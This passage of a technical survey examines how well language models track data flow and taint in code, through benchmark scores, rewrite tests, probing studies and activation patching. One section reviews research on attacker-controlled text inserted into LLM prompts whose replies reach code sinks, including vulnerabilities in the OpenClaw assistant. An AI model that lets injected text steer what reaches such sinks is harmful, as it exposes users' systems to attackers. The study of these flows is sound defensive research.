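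They used these functions to generate 12,553 questions about data dependency, control dependency and information flow. A data dependency is a chain of one or more data-flow edges. In a control dependency, one line determines whether another runs. Information flow combines the two, so it includes the implicit flows that some taint analyses leave out. For the original four-line program, a data-dependency question might be whether `name` on line 1 affects `query` on line 3. The correct answer is yes, with a path through `key` on line 2. If `key = "guest"` were inserted between lines 2 and 3, the answer would be no.

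Xie and colleagues couldn't get the correct answers from an existing analyser, because most work on a compiler's intermediate form instead of the source text, and they knew of none that handled Python precisely enough. They wrote a tool to propose labels, and two of the researchers checked the labels by hand, each spending about 37 minutes per function. The two agreed on 87.5% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

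They also tried to make guessing hard. In most of the questions with the answer "no", the program assigns the variable above the target but doesn't feed it into the target. When they sampled information-flow questions at random instead, Claude 3.5 gave a correct path for 37.7% of the Java dependencies, up from 31.5%.

A model had to say whether a dependency exists and, if so, name every step of one path. In a separate task it had to list everything the target depends on. These are the scores of four of the ten models on a subset of 1,584 questions, in per cent:

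| Model | Data: yes/no (F1) | Data: correct path | Data: exact list | Information flow: yes/no (F1) | Information flow: correct path | Information flow: exact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 93.2 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 52.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 90.4 | 49.4 | 94.8 | 68.7 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 76.9 | 69.3 | 20.6 | 81.6 | 39.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.2 | 39.5 | 3.0 | 74.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

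A model that always answered yes would get an F1 of about 52% on data dependency and 73% on information flow, where more than half of the correct answers are yes. Llama's 74.5% on information flow is therefore hardly better than answering yes every time without analyzing the code.

The path scores are shares of all true dependencies, so a model loses points both for missing a dependency and for giving a wrong path. On data dependency, o3 said yes to 93% of the true cases and gave a fully correct path for 86%, so nearly all of its correct answers came with a correct path. Llama said yes to 87% but gave a correct path for only 40%, so more than half of its correct answers came without one.

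Failed paths from the stronger models were mostly missing steps. On average, only 3% of the links in o3's information-flow paths joined variables with no dependency between them, but each path skipped about half a step. The list scores are low for a similar reason. A target has 17 information-flow sources on average, and a list that omits one counts as wrong. o3's data-dependency lists contained 91% of the true sources, but only 42% of the lists were exactly right.

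Longer chains should lower the path score even if no single link is hard. A model that gets each link right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, gives a correct five-link path only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. Xie and colleagues analyse difficulty by properties of the function, such as its length and number of conditions, rather than by the number of links. The rate of correct paths was 8.9 to 15.8% lower for functions of more than 80 lines than for functions of at most 40. It fell by 24.4 to 44.6% as the number of conditions grew, so branching seems to matter more than length.

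F1 fell most when the source appeared below the target, as can happen in a loop, where a value assigned late in one pass affects an earlier line in the next. The largest drop on such questions was 49.5%, for Claude 3.7. Part of the reason may be that attention reaches only earlier positions. The vector at the target therefore can't hold anything about an assignment further down, and the model has to make the connection at a later token. Adding a worked example of such a case to the prompt didn't help Claude 3.5.

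Asking for a path also changes the yes-or-no answer. When Xie and colleagues stopped asking for one, precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) rose and recall (the share of true dependencies found) fell. Models are apparently more likely to answer yes when they also have to describe the dependency.

All ten models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports two reruns of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the control-dependency questions. The rate of correct paths was 92.3% originally, and 100% and 96.9% in the reruns. Both reruns used the same prompts, so differences of a few points between models may come from the scoring code or from chance.

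### From attacker-controlled text to a sink

CoRe's questions have no untrusted sources, sinks or sanitizers, so they test only the links that taint tracking needs. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked about taint itself in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. Their Python programs insert text into a prompt, send the prompt to a language model and use the model's reply, for instance by running it as code. The question was whether an attacker who controls the inserted text could influence what reaches a particular sink.

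The dataset contains 353 combinations of inserted text and sink from 62 files. Three reviewers judged each combination, and the majority answered yes for 110 and no for 243. Four current models were then given the source code, the prompt template, an actual reply, the inserted text and the location of the sink. A model that always answered yes would have 31.2% precision and 100% recall.

| Model | Whole question: precision (%) | Whole question: recall (%) | Split question: precision (%) | Split question: recall (%) |
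|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.4 | 39.1 | 72.5 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 72.8 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 58.1 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen-3.7+ | 69.6 | 53.9 | 73.5 | 88.2 |

When asked the whole question, GPT-5.5 missed 67 of the 110 real flows. The last two columns suggest that the misses don't come from an inability to follow data through code. For those columns, Xu and colleagues first used labels from three models to decide whether the inserted text leaves any trace in the reply. If it leaves none, the answer is no. Otherwise, the tested model saw only the source code and the sink, and judged whether the reply can reach the sink.

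Recall rose to between 88% and 94%. The preliminary filter can only change answers to "no", so the extra flows detected must be due to the narrower question. Precision rose too, so the models weren't just answering "yes" more often. Most of the original misses were apparently failures to predict what a language model does with a piece of text, which is a different skill from tracing variables.

The paper's exact figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. Its error analysis lists 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms for the split method, but GPT-5.5's rates work out to 7 missed flows and about 39 false alarms, and the other rows don't match either.

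### Rewrites that leave the behaviour alone

A model that tracks data flow should give the same verdict on a function after a rewrite that doesn't change what the code does. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, tested this on models of up to 34 billion parameters, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. They made 48,182 new versions of 23,144 C and C++ functions, using four kinds of rewrite and changing one place at a time. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on vulnerable functions and its accuracy on safe ones, so random guessing scores 50%.

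The most damaging rewrite negates a condition and swaps its branches:

```c
if (ok) { use(p); } else { stop(); }     // before
if (!ok) { stop(); } else { use(p); }    // after
```

This lowered performance by 15.8% on average. Splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by only 1.3%. The other two rewrites, turning one kind of loop into another and reversing a comparison, had effects in between. In separate tests, replacing all variable names and strings with neutral labels such as `VAR0` lowered balanced accuracy by 1%. Removing the line breaks lowered it by about 6.9% for PDBERT, a small model trained to predict control and data dependencies.

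Li and colleagues suggest that swapping the branches makes the models lose long-distance dependencies by pushing unrelated code between lines that belong together. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Swapping the branches also inverts the check, which could mislead a model that has learned to associate certain checks with safety. And because a function with ten branches produces ten rewritten versions, the rewritten set gives more weight to functions with many branches, which are harder anyway. Inserting irrelevant lines without changing the condition would test the effect of distance more cleanly.

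One model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average across the rewrites. Li and colleagues credit its training, which taught it to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same code. But a model can give stable verdicts without tracking data flow. A classifier that only counts words would hardly be affected if two branches were swapped, because almost all the words stay the same. So a large drop is evidence against tracking, but a small one could mean either that the model tracks data flow or that it relies on a cue the rewrite left intact.

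Supplying the data-flow edges was evidently not enough for models to reach the right verdict. Li and colleagues added sentences to the prompt stating which occurrence of a variable gets its value from which other. Without worked examples in the prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.4% for the largest DeepSeek-Coder model, stayed about the same for GPT-4 (60.0% and 59.6%) and fell from 59.4% to 57.4% for GPT-4o Mini.

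### Code text against syntax trees

Changing the format of the whole program also disturbs surface cues. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, compared ordinary code text with syntax trees, which spell out how statements and expressions nest. They fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on about 3,100 C and C++ examples and tested them on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 safe Java programs. The false-positive rate is the share of safe programs that a model flags.

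| Fine-tuning | Test input | Qwen3-8B: false-positive rate | Qwen3-8B: recall | Llama 3.1-8B: false-positive rate | Llama 3.1-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | text | 0.763 | 0.830 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| None | tree | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| On text | text | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| On text | tree | 0.583 | 0.723 | 0.905 | 0.939 |
| On trees | tree | 0.995 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

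In the fourth row, a Qwen model trained on text raised far fewer false alarms when it received trees, a format absent from its fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on text had taught the model to react to C and C++ names and idioms, and that the tree format breaks up those patterns. The effect was largest for weak random-number generators, where a class name such as `Random` or `SecureRandom` mostly determines the answer. The false-positive rate fell by 0.53 for that category, but by only 0.10 for command injection.

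But recall also fell. A better measure is recall minus the false-positive rate, which is zero when a model flags programs at random. For the text-trained Qwen model, this difference rose from 8 points on text to 14 on trees. Most of the reduction in false alarms therefore came from flagging fewer programs overall. More training made things worse, and after about 70,700 examples the model flagged every safe program.

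The results for SQL injection are especially poor. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 99.3% of the vulnerable programs and 99.1% of the safe ones, so its verdicts reflected almost none of the information about taint that it may have held internally.

### Where the strongest models stand

Frontier models are far ahead of these. In late 2026 they often do security work as agents that can search code and run analysis tools, so their unaided answers understate what they can find. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) measures a related skill, reasoning across functions in compiled programs. A correct answer is a complete set of call sites. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 24 of 50 tasks without tools and on 81 of 100 with static-analysis tools. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 16 of 50 without tools and 72 of 100 with them. As with CoRe's lists, the errors were mostly omissions. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 27 wrong answers without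 tools, 25 were wrong only because they missed call sites, and one only because it included a decoy.

*Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) used DroidBench, a set of 190 small cases, to compare a taint analysis method based on a language model with FlowDroid, an established analyser for Android apps. The language model method got a higher F1, mainly because it found flows that FlowDroid missed. DroidBench is public and widely used, so the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

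These studies offer less evidence on real vulnerabilities. Xu and colleagues tested six from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, using the code before and after each repair. When a model received the whole question at once, it found four of the six vulnerabilities and raised one false alarm. When the question was split into parts, it judged all twelve versions correctly. In both cases the model was told which sink to check, which removes much of the work of finding a vulnerability.

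Most studies of models' internals use open models far smaller than these, because researchers need a model's weights to read or change its activations. They therefore can't infer much about Claude Opus 5 from a missing taint representation in an eight-billion-parameter model, or about the smaller model from a good answer by Claude Opus 5.

### Reasoning on the page, and answers that rest on a cue

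Even a model that answers well may do much of its tracking in the text it writes. When asked about the four-line program, it can write that `key` comes from `name`, then that `query` contains `key`, then that `query` reaches the database. At each step it needs to find only one link, because the text already records the earlier ones. It can therefore answer correctly without carrying a taint label through the whole chain in its activations.

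In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) show how reliable such written steps can be. They had deepseek-chat predict the output of 135 short Python programs step by step, then checked the factual claims in its reasoning against the programs. None of its 337 claims about control and data flow was wrong. The few errors concerned values in a particular run, such as a miscounted length. With written reasoning, the model predicted 98% and 100% of the outputs correctly on the two sets of programs. It still got 88% and 89% right when it answered directly, so it could do most of this work without writing out the steps, at least for short programs.

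When the same model audited 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, it judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs, or 11 when given facts from a static analyser. Its statements about the code were almost always accurate, but it failed because it overlooked things or misjudged what they meant. A wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost track of the data.

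A correct verdict can be just as misleading if it rests on a surface cue instead of data flow, and notes from a tool can act as such a cue. In their main study, Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations on functions with false notes added. Notes claiming that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations, even though the models were also given the code. Notes that falsely reported that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models' responses contradicted them far more often. When deepseek-chat had to check each note against the code in a separate step, its accuracy on functions with notes that falsely reported a check as present rose by 12 points, so it was able to check the code but often didn't before giving a verdict.

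An experimenter can test what a model computes internally by requiring an immediate one-word answer, which leaves no room for written steps, and by using matched programs on which the known cues fail. CoRe doesn't meet the first condition, since its prompts contain worked explanations and six of its ten models reason before they answer. Even under both conditions, a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model lacks the information. In most of the failures that Karim and colleagues examined, a probe could still recover the correct value, which is why researchers also compare prompted answers with probe results.

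## Probes for data-flow links and program state

No published study appears to have trained a probe to predict whether the variable at a given token holds tainted data, which is the central question of taint analysis. The nearest evidence comes from probes for single data-flow edges and for the state of a running program. Even a perfect edge probe would not show whether a model tracks taint, because edges are only one part of taint tracking. Vulnerability probes, such as those in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), predict whether a whole function is vulnerable, not whether a particular variable is tainted.

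The closest thing to a taint probe reads a different property of variables. A research post, *how language models understand nullability*, describes a probe for whether a variable is *nullable*, meaning that it may hold Python's empty value `None`. Nullability moves through a program much as taint does:

```python
user = find_user(name)      # gives None if there is no such user
account = user
if account is None:
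    return
print(account.email)
```

`find_user` resembles a source, and the second line passes the possible `None` to `account`. The last line resembles a sink because it would crash on `None`, and the check before it resembles a sanitizer.

According to the post, models first learn to handle nullability within a small stretch of code, satisfying many of the requirements of Python's type checker, and later learn how it flows across a program. Their internal concept of nullability also develops as they get larger and train for longer. If taint behaves the same way, a small model might represent it right after the source and lose it a few assignments later. Anyone who builds a taint probe should therefore report its score separately for each number of data-flow edges between the source and the variable.

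Nullability is probably an easier property than taint, though, because words such as `None` and `Optional` often appear near a nullable variable. In the original four-line program, nothing near `key` on line 3 marks it as tainted.

### How edge probing works

An edge probe takes a model's vectors at two positions, $i$ and $j$, and predicts whether a data-flow edge joins them. The simplest version puts the two vectors end to end and applies a linear classifier:

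$$s(i,j) = u \cdot h_i + v \cdot h_j + b$$

This version can't match assignments to their uses. Suppose a program has two assignments, 1 and 2, and two later uses, A and B, with edges only from 1 to A and from 2 to B. Whatever the weights are,

$$s(1,A) + s(2,B) = s(1,B) + s(2,A)$$

The two linked pairs therefore can't both score above the two unlinked ones, and the AUROC over the four pairs is exactly 0.5. The probe can learn that some tokens look like values that later code will use, but not which use belongs to which assignment. The usual fix is an MLP, or a term that multiplies the two vectors together, $h_i^\top M h_j$. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the matrix $M$ has almost 17 million weights, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise.

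*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) applies the end-to-end version to an agent, Qwen3-32B, that carried out retail tasks by calling tools. The probe had to predict whether one call depended on an earlier one. The 105 runs yielded 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of them dependent. The probe's input for each pair is 10,240 numbers, about nine times the number of pairs, so without its penalty on large weights it could fit almost any labels in the training data. The paper reports that the dependencies are linearly decodable. But the probe's score is a sum of two separate terms, one for each call, so its success must come from information about each call on its own, such as that a customer lookup usually feeds some later call.

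The choice of unlinked pairs matters just as much. In the original four-line program, an edge joins two lines exactly when they are adjacent, and also exactly when they share a variable. A probe could classify all six pairs of lines correctly from either cue. Good negative examples have to share a name with the use, and to lie at least as close to it as the true assignment does:

```python
key = name
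if preview:
    key = "guest"
    print(key)
else:
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + key + "'")
```

The nearest assignment above the query is `key = "guest"`, but no edge joins the two because they lie on different branches. The value in the query comes from the first line. Both assignments use the same name, so matching names can't distinguish them, and choosing the nearest one gives the wrong answer.

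Variables in different scopes provide more negatives of this kind, since two functions can each have their own variable called `key`. *Beyond Syntax How Do LLMs Understand Code* trained residual-stream probes for variable declarations and function scope in several programming languages. It reports that the models represent these concepts independently of the language. Representing scope would be useful for tracking data flow, because a model that ignored it would link the wrong variables.

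### Seven models and their dependence graphs

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to recover whole graphs from CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5, CodeT5+, StarCoder and CodeLlama. They used one collection of Java programs and one of C and C++ programs. From each program they extracted a syntax tree, graphs of its data and control dependencies, and a control flow graph, which links each statement to those that can run next.

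Their probe received two pieces of code, each of which could be several tokens long. A small attention layer, trained as part of the probe, condensed each piece into one vector, and an MLP predicted whether the graph linked the two. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If there are equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and the probe classifies a share $p$ of each correctly, the coefficient is $2p - 1$, so 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy.

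The probes recovered syntax best, with coefficients above 0.7. CodeBERT passed 0.6 on data and control dependence, although its training included no data-flow information. CodeT5 did best on both kinds of dependence, ahead of GraphCodeBERT, which was trained on data-flow edges. All the models did worst on control flow. The larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, had no clear advantage over much smaller ones, and the probes worked best on the larger models' early layers. Ma and colleagues suspect that the larger models have learned these relations but store them in a form that is harder to read.

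Another task was to predict from a model's representations whether two statements belonged to the same dependence graph, which can require following several edges. GraphCodeBERT did best on the Java programs, and its training on data flow may have helped with longer chains. In CodeT5+, scores dropped sharply from the encoder, where each token can draw on the whole program, to the decoder, where it can draw only on earlier tokens.

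These results may partly reflect matching variable names rather than tracking data flow. The negative examples were pairs without an edge, not matched for names or distance. Statements that depend on each other's data usually share a variable, so a probe that compared names would do well on these pairs. An MLP behind a trained attention layer could easily learn that comparison, and the method includes no control task. *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses* (2023) warns that repetitive tokens in code can inflate probe accuracy, and corrects for memorisation with a version of selectivity. Ma and colleagues did run their probes on the embedding layer, before attention has moved any information. Names are already available there, so any improvement from that layer to later ones is better evidence of data-flow tracking than the coefficients.

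They also counted attention heads that gave significantly more weight to tokens with a data dependence than to others. CodeBERT had 133 such heads out of 144 on Java and 115 on C and C++. CodeLlama had 100 on Java and 977 on C and C++. Because CodeLlama's count changes nearly tenfold between languages, it probably doesn't measure a stable ability. The distance between dependent tokens is a likely cause, because a head that merely attends to nearby code will pass the test wherever dependent statements are close together.

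### What thresholds and clusters can hide

Anand and colleagues show that the fixed attention threshold of 0.3 discussed earlier can greatly distort results. A token's attention weights within one head add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, but a token in a program usually has more than three relations. At this threshold, heads could have high precision, but recall was very low. Anand and colleagues instead used 0.05, where F1 peaked for most heads. The best heads then recovered 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations.

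Previous work had concluded that the last two layers represent syntax best, but with the new threshold, Anand and colleagues found that the share of encoded relations declined in the deeper layers of encoder-only models. A threshold of 0.05 is still somewhat arbitrary. A token in a long function can spread its attention over more tokens, so individual weights may fall below the threshold without any loss of information.

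The main finding was that attention connected syntactic tokens (keywords, operators and brackets) with each other and identifiers (names of variables and functions) with each other, but largely failed to connect the two groups. In the code `if ignore is None`, for example, one of CodeBERT's best heads linked `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`. The study measured this by counting how many edges must be added or removed to turn the attention graph into the program's syntax graph. Including the relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers raised the count per token by a factor of 1.5 to 2, whereas the count would have fallen if attention already contained those relations.

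The models' vectors had a similar gap. Anand and colleagues tried to recover the distance between keywords and identifiers in the syntax tree from GraphCodeBERT's last layer. In `if var1:`, for example, the keyword and the variable are two steps apart, while in `if var1 == var2:` the keyword is three steps from each variable. With five possible answers, accuracy was 79% for pairs two steps apart and 49% for pairs six steps apart.

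They infer that the models can't work out how a condition is evaluated or which path a program will take, and suggest that this may be a fundamental limit of transformers. These conclusions go too far, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct paths for more than 90% of CoRe's control-dependency questions, though it could reason in writing first. Information about a condition can also reach a keyword through an intermediate token or several heads, without any single large attention weight between the two.

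The data-flow results have attracted less attention than they deserve. Anand and colleagues took pairs of identifiers and sorted them into three classes. "Comes from" joins two occurrences of one variable, "computed from" joins an assigned variable to the variables on the right-hand side, and the rest have no edge. Instead of training a classifier, they grouped the vectors into clusters and assigned each new pair to a cluster. These are the accuracies for five of the models, in per cent:

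| Model | No edge | Comes from | Computed from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 71 | 94 | 93 |
| CodeT5 | 57 | 86 | 90 |
| CodeT5+ (770 million parameters) | 63 | 89 | 92 |
| CodeRL | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| CodeGen | 63 | 86 | 92 |

The column for pairs without an edge shows that, with CodeT5+, the method put 37% of these pairs into one of the two edge classes. If 10 of every 100 pairs in a program had an edge, it would find about 9 of them and add about 33 false ones, so nearly four in five of the edges it reported would be wrong. Relying on names or closeness could produce this pattern, because many unlinked identifiers share a name or stand side by side. The study avoids the problem of a powerful trained probe, but it doesn't match linked and unlinked pairs by name or distance.

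It also doesn't settle whether models store data flow linearly. Anand and colleagues inferred nonlinear storage from the number of clusters, which was seven for GraphCodeBERT's three classes. But they placed the two vectors of each pair end to end, so the algebra of the four pairs applies here too:

$$[h_1; h_A] + [h_2; h_B] = [h_1; h_B] + [h_2; h_A]$$

The two linked pairs have the same midpoint as the two unlinked pairs. When all four pairs occur, no flat boundary can therefore separate the classes, even if each vector stores its variable's identity linearly. This makes a linear probe unsuitable for edges built like this, but it could still work for a property stored at a single token, as a taint label might be.

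### A robot on a grid

Program state is a stricter test than data-flow edges, because a probe can't recover it by comparing two names. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained from scratch on programs for Karel, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The programs have no variables, branches or loops.

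Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program, which had 6 to 10 commands. The examples never showed the grid between commands. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands it had written so far and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They averaged the model's vectors over its layers and trained probes to predict these three features from the averages. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, an MLP with one hidden layer 79.1%, and an MLP with two hidden layers 82.3%.

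Memory of finished programs can't explain these scores, because every training program had at least six commands and the training data never included the result of running only one to five. After such short sequences, the largest probe still identified the direction 87 to 89% of the time. Accuracy for position fell from 93% after one command to 63% after eight, which is consistent with small errors accumulating at each step.

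The probes also predicted states that the model had yet to reach. Jin and Rinard compared them with a baseline that knows the robot's true current state and assumes it won't change:

| | Current state (%) | One command later (%) | Two commands later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
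| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the largest probe beats the baseline, and only at two commands, by 1.7 points. Its score also declines more slowly than the baseline's, which suggests that it has some information about what the model will write. This is fairly weak evidence of planning, but the baseline is good, and later work on coding agents could have used it.

A bigger concern is that the probe itself might interpret the program. If the model's vector contained the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, a capable MLP could learn to run the commands. Ordinary control tasks don't test for this, because random labels would destroy the structure that the MLP exploits. Jin and Rinard tested for it by changing what the commands mean. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the same vectors. If the vectors held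 only the starting grids and the commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

In the "flip" version, the two turning commands swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command means something else, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. The scores for the current state, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
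| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings. In the second half of training, the gap between the original and flip scores widened as the model got better at writing correct programs. Both results are evidence against the idea that the vectors contain only a list of commands.

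The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. The adversarial comparison isn't quite fair, because a probe that ran the commands itself would have more to compute under the adversarial meanings. The two marker commands originally had no effect on any of the three features, but under the adversarial meanings every command turns or moves the robot. The flip comparison avoids this problem, and the largest probe lost only 1.7 points on it. But a small gap doesn't mean that the model contributes little, because a probe that reads the robot's true state can also get much of the flip version right by mirroring that state.

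The original probes may have another advantage, because the prompt includes the grids that result from the original meanings. If the vector carried over the robot's final position from these grids, that would help the original probes most near the end of a program. But their accuracy falls at the latest steps, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

This study has the best controls of those covered here. The programs have no variable names for a probe to match, the state depends on all the commands so far rather than just a nearby token, and the test with changed command meanings directly addresses the concern that the probe itself computes the state. However, the model is small and was trained on a toy language without variables, so the study doesn't test taint tracking.

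### From robot positions to taint labels

Jin and Rinard's three features form an *abstract interpretation* of the program, and taint analysis can be built on the same theory. An abstract interpretation replaces exact values with coarser ones and gives each operation a rule that works on the coarser values. For example, an interpretation that keeps only the signs of numbers has the rule that a negative times a positive is negative.

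Taint analysis needs only two coarse values. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) orders them and defines how they combine:

$$\text{clean} \sqsubseteq \text{tainted}, \qquad \text{clean} \sqcup \text{tainted} = \text{tainted}$$

$\sqcup$ merges the labels that different paths give a variable, and the propagation rules introduced earlier update the labels at each statement. A model that tracked taint through a program would track these labels roughly as Jin and Rinard's model appears to track the robot's position.

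Karel programs never branch, so that model never had to merge two paths. More fundamentally, taint depends on a value's history, whereas the robot's position can be read from the grid at any given moment. The string `guest` is tainted if a user typed it and clean if the programmer wrote it into the code. A model could therefore track the contents of every variable perfectly without recording where they came from.

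### Coding agents and programs not yet written

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for program state in models that edit real software. They ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 as agents that read files, change code and run tests. The data cover 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks from the SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro benchmarks, with a median of 52 steps per attempt.

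After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed the full test suite, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any previously passing test now failed. The results of these four checks were the labels, which applied until the next edit. They trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream at five layers to predict the labels, and kept all attempts at the same task on one side of the split.

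The best probes predicted whether code passed the full test suite with an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes on middle layers generally worked best. The probes for test results also worked on the other benchmark without retraining, but their AUROC dropped by 0.04 to 0.09.

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label several steps later. For Laguna and the full test suite, the AUROC went as follows:

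| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

They call the distance over which such predictions work the agent's *latent programming horizon*, and put it at roughly 25 steps.

Probe capacity is the best-controlled part of this study. The probes are linear, and their AUROC fell to 0.50 when Silva and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels. However, shuffling can't rule out that the probes rely on cues that correlate with the label, and an agent's work contains several such cues.

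The most obvious is whether the agent has edited anything yet. The data include positions before the first edit, labelled according to the original program. That program fails the full test suite, because fixing it is the task. Suppose that half of all positions come before the first edit, and that half of the remaining ones belong to programs that pass. A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened would rank every passing position above two thirds of the failing ones and tie with the rest:

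$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

These proportions are invented, and the match with Qwen's best score is a coincidence, but the example shows how well a probe could score without any information about the code's quality. Testing only on positions after the first edit would remove this cue. Test output is another possible shortcut, because an agent that has just run its tests has the results in its context. A probe might detect the word "failed" rather than anything the model computed about the program.

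The evidence for prediction at long horizons has a similar weakness. Agents made an average of 3.5 edits per attempt, and the label can change only at an edit, so the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the current one. A comparison with Jin and Rinard's baseline, which assumes that nothing changes, would show how much of the probe's performance comes from predicting changes. Task difficulty could also explain why the AUROC levels off above 0.5 at long distances. An agent failing at a hard task now will probably still be failing 50 steps later, and splitting the data by task doesn't stop a probe from recognising that a task is hard.

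*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies a probe to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's hidden states at the end of a programming task's description, before the model has written any code, to predict whether its solution will be correct. Prompt length does not explain the probe's success, because length alone predicted correctness far less well, even with nonlinear models, and removing it from the vectors lowered the probe's score only slightly. No program exists yet whose state the model could represent, so the probe must be detecting either a plan for one or how hard the task is for the model. The agent probes could be using the same information.

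Even with these cues removed, a probe for whether a program passes the tests would detect a property of the whole program and wouldn't locate any variable or flow. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it also wouldn't show that the agent acts on the information. To test that, they propose shifting the model's vectors along a probe's direction and checking whether the agent's edits change.

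## Interventions on chains of variable assignments

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they decode, so researchers also intervene on the activations, usually by activation patching. They have applied it to chains of assignments in which each variable copies an earlier one, a very simple kind of data flow.

### Copying one activation across

Take two programs that differ only in the number on line 1:

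```python
a = 3        # program 2 has a = 5
c = 7
b = a
print(b)
```

A model that follows the assignments answers 3 for program 1 and 5 for program 2. To test whether it uses the vector at the `a` on line 3, an experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on program 2 and save the vector at that `a` in one layer, say layer 10.
2. Run the model on program 1, but replace the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one.
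3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the answer moves from 3 towards 5.

The `a` on line 3 is the same token in both programs, so any difference between its two vectors must have come from line 1 through attention.

The answer often moves only part of the way, so experimenters measure the shift in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Let $g$ be the logit of 5 minus the logit of 3. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, use a normalised score of this form:

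$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{program 1}}}{g_{\text{program 2}} - g_{\text{program 1}}}$$

If $g$ is −4 for program 1, 4 for program 2 and 2 for the patched run, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75.

Some patches succeed in any model. Replacing the vector for `3` before the first layer turns program 1 into program 2, and replacing the last position's vector after the last layer copies the finished answer. Only patches at the positions and layers in between are informative. If one works, the vector depended on the number and later layers used it, at least for this pair of programs.

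A patch that doesn't change the answer is harder to interpret. The vector on line 3 might hold only a pointer, meaning information about which line to read. Both programs have the same pointer to line 1, so the patched model would still retrieve 3 from there. Detecting pointers requires programs that differ in a link, such as `b = a` and `b = c`. The number might also reach the answer by two routes, so that replacing one leaves the other intact. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two directions of patching. Restoring an intact activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient for the right answer, while putting a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary.

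### A transformer that learns to follow assignments

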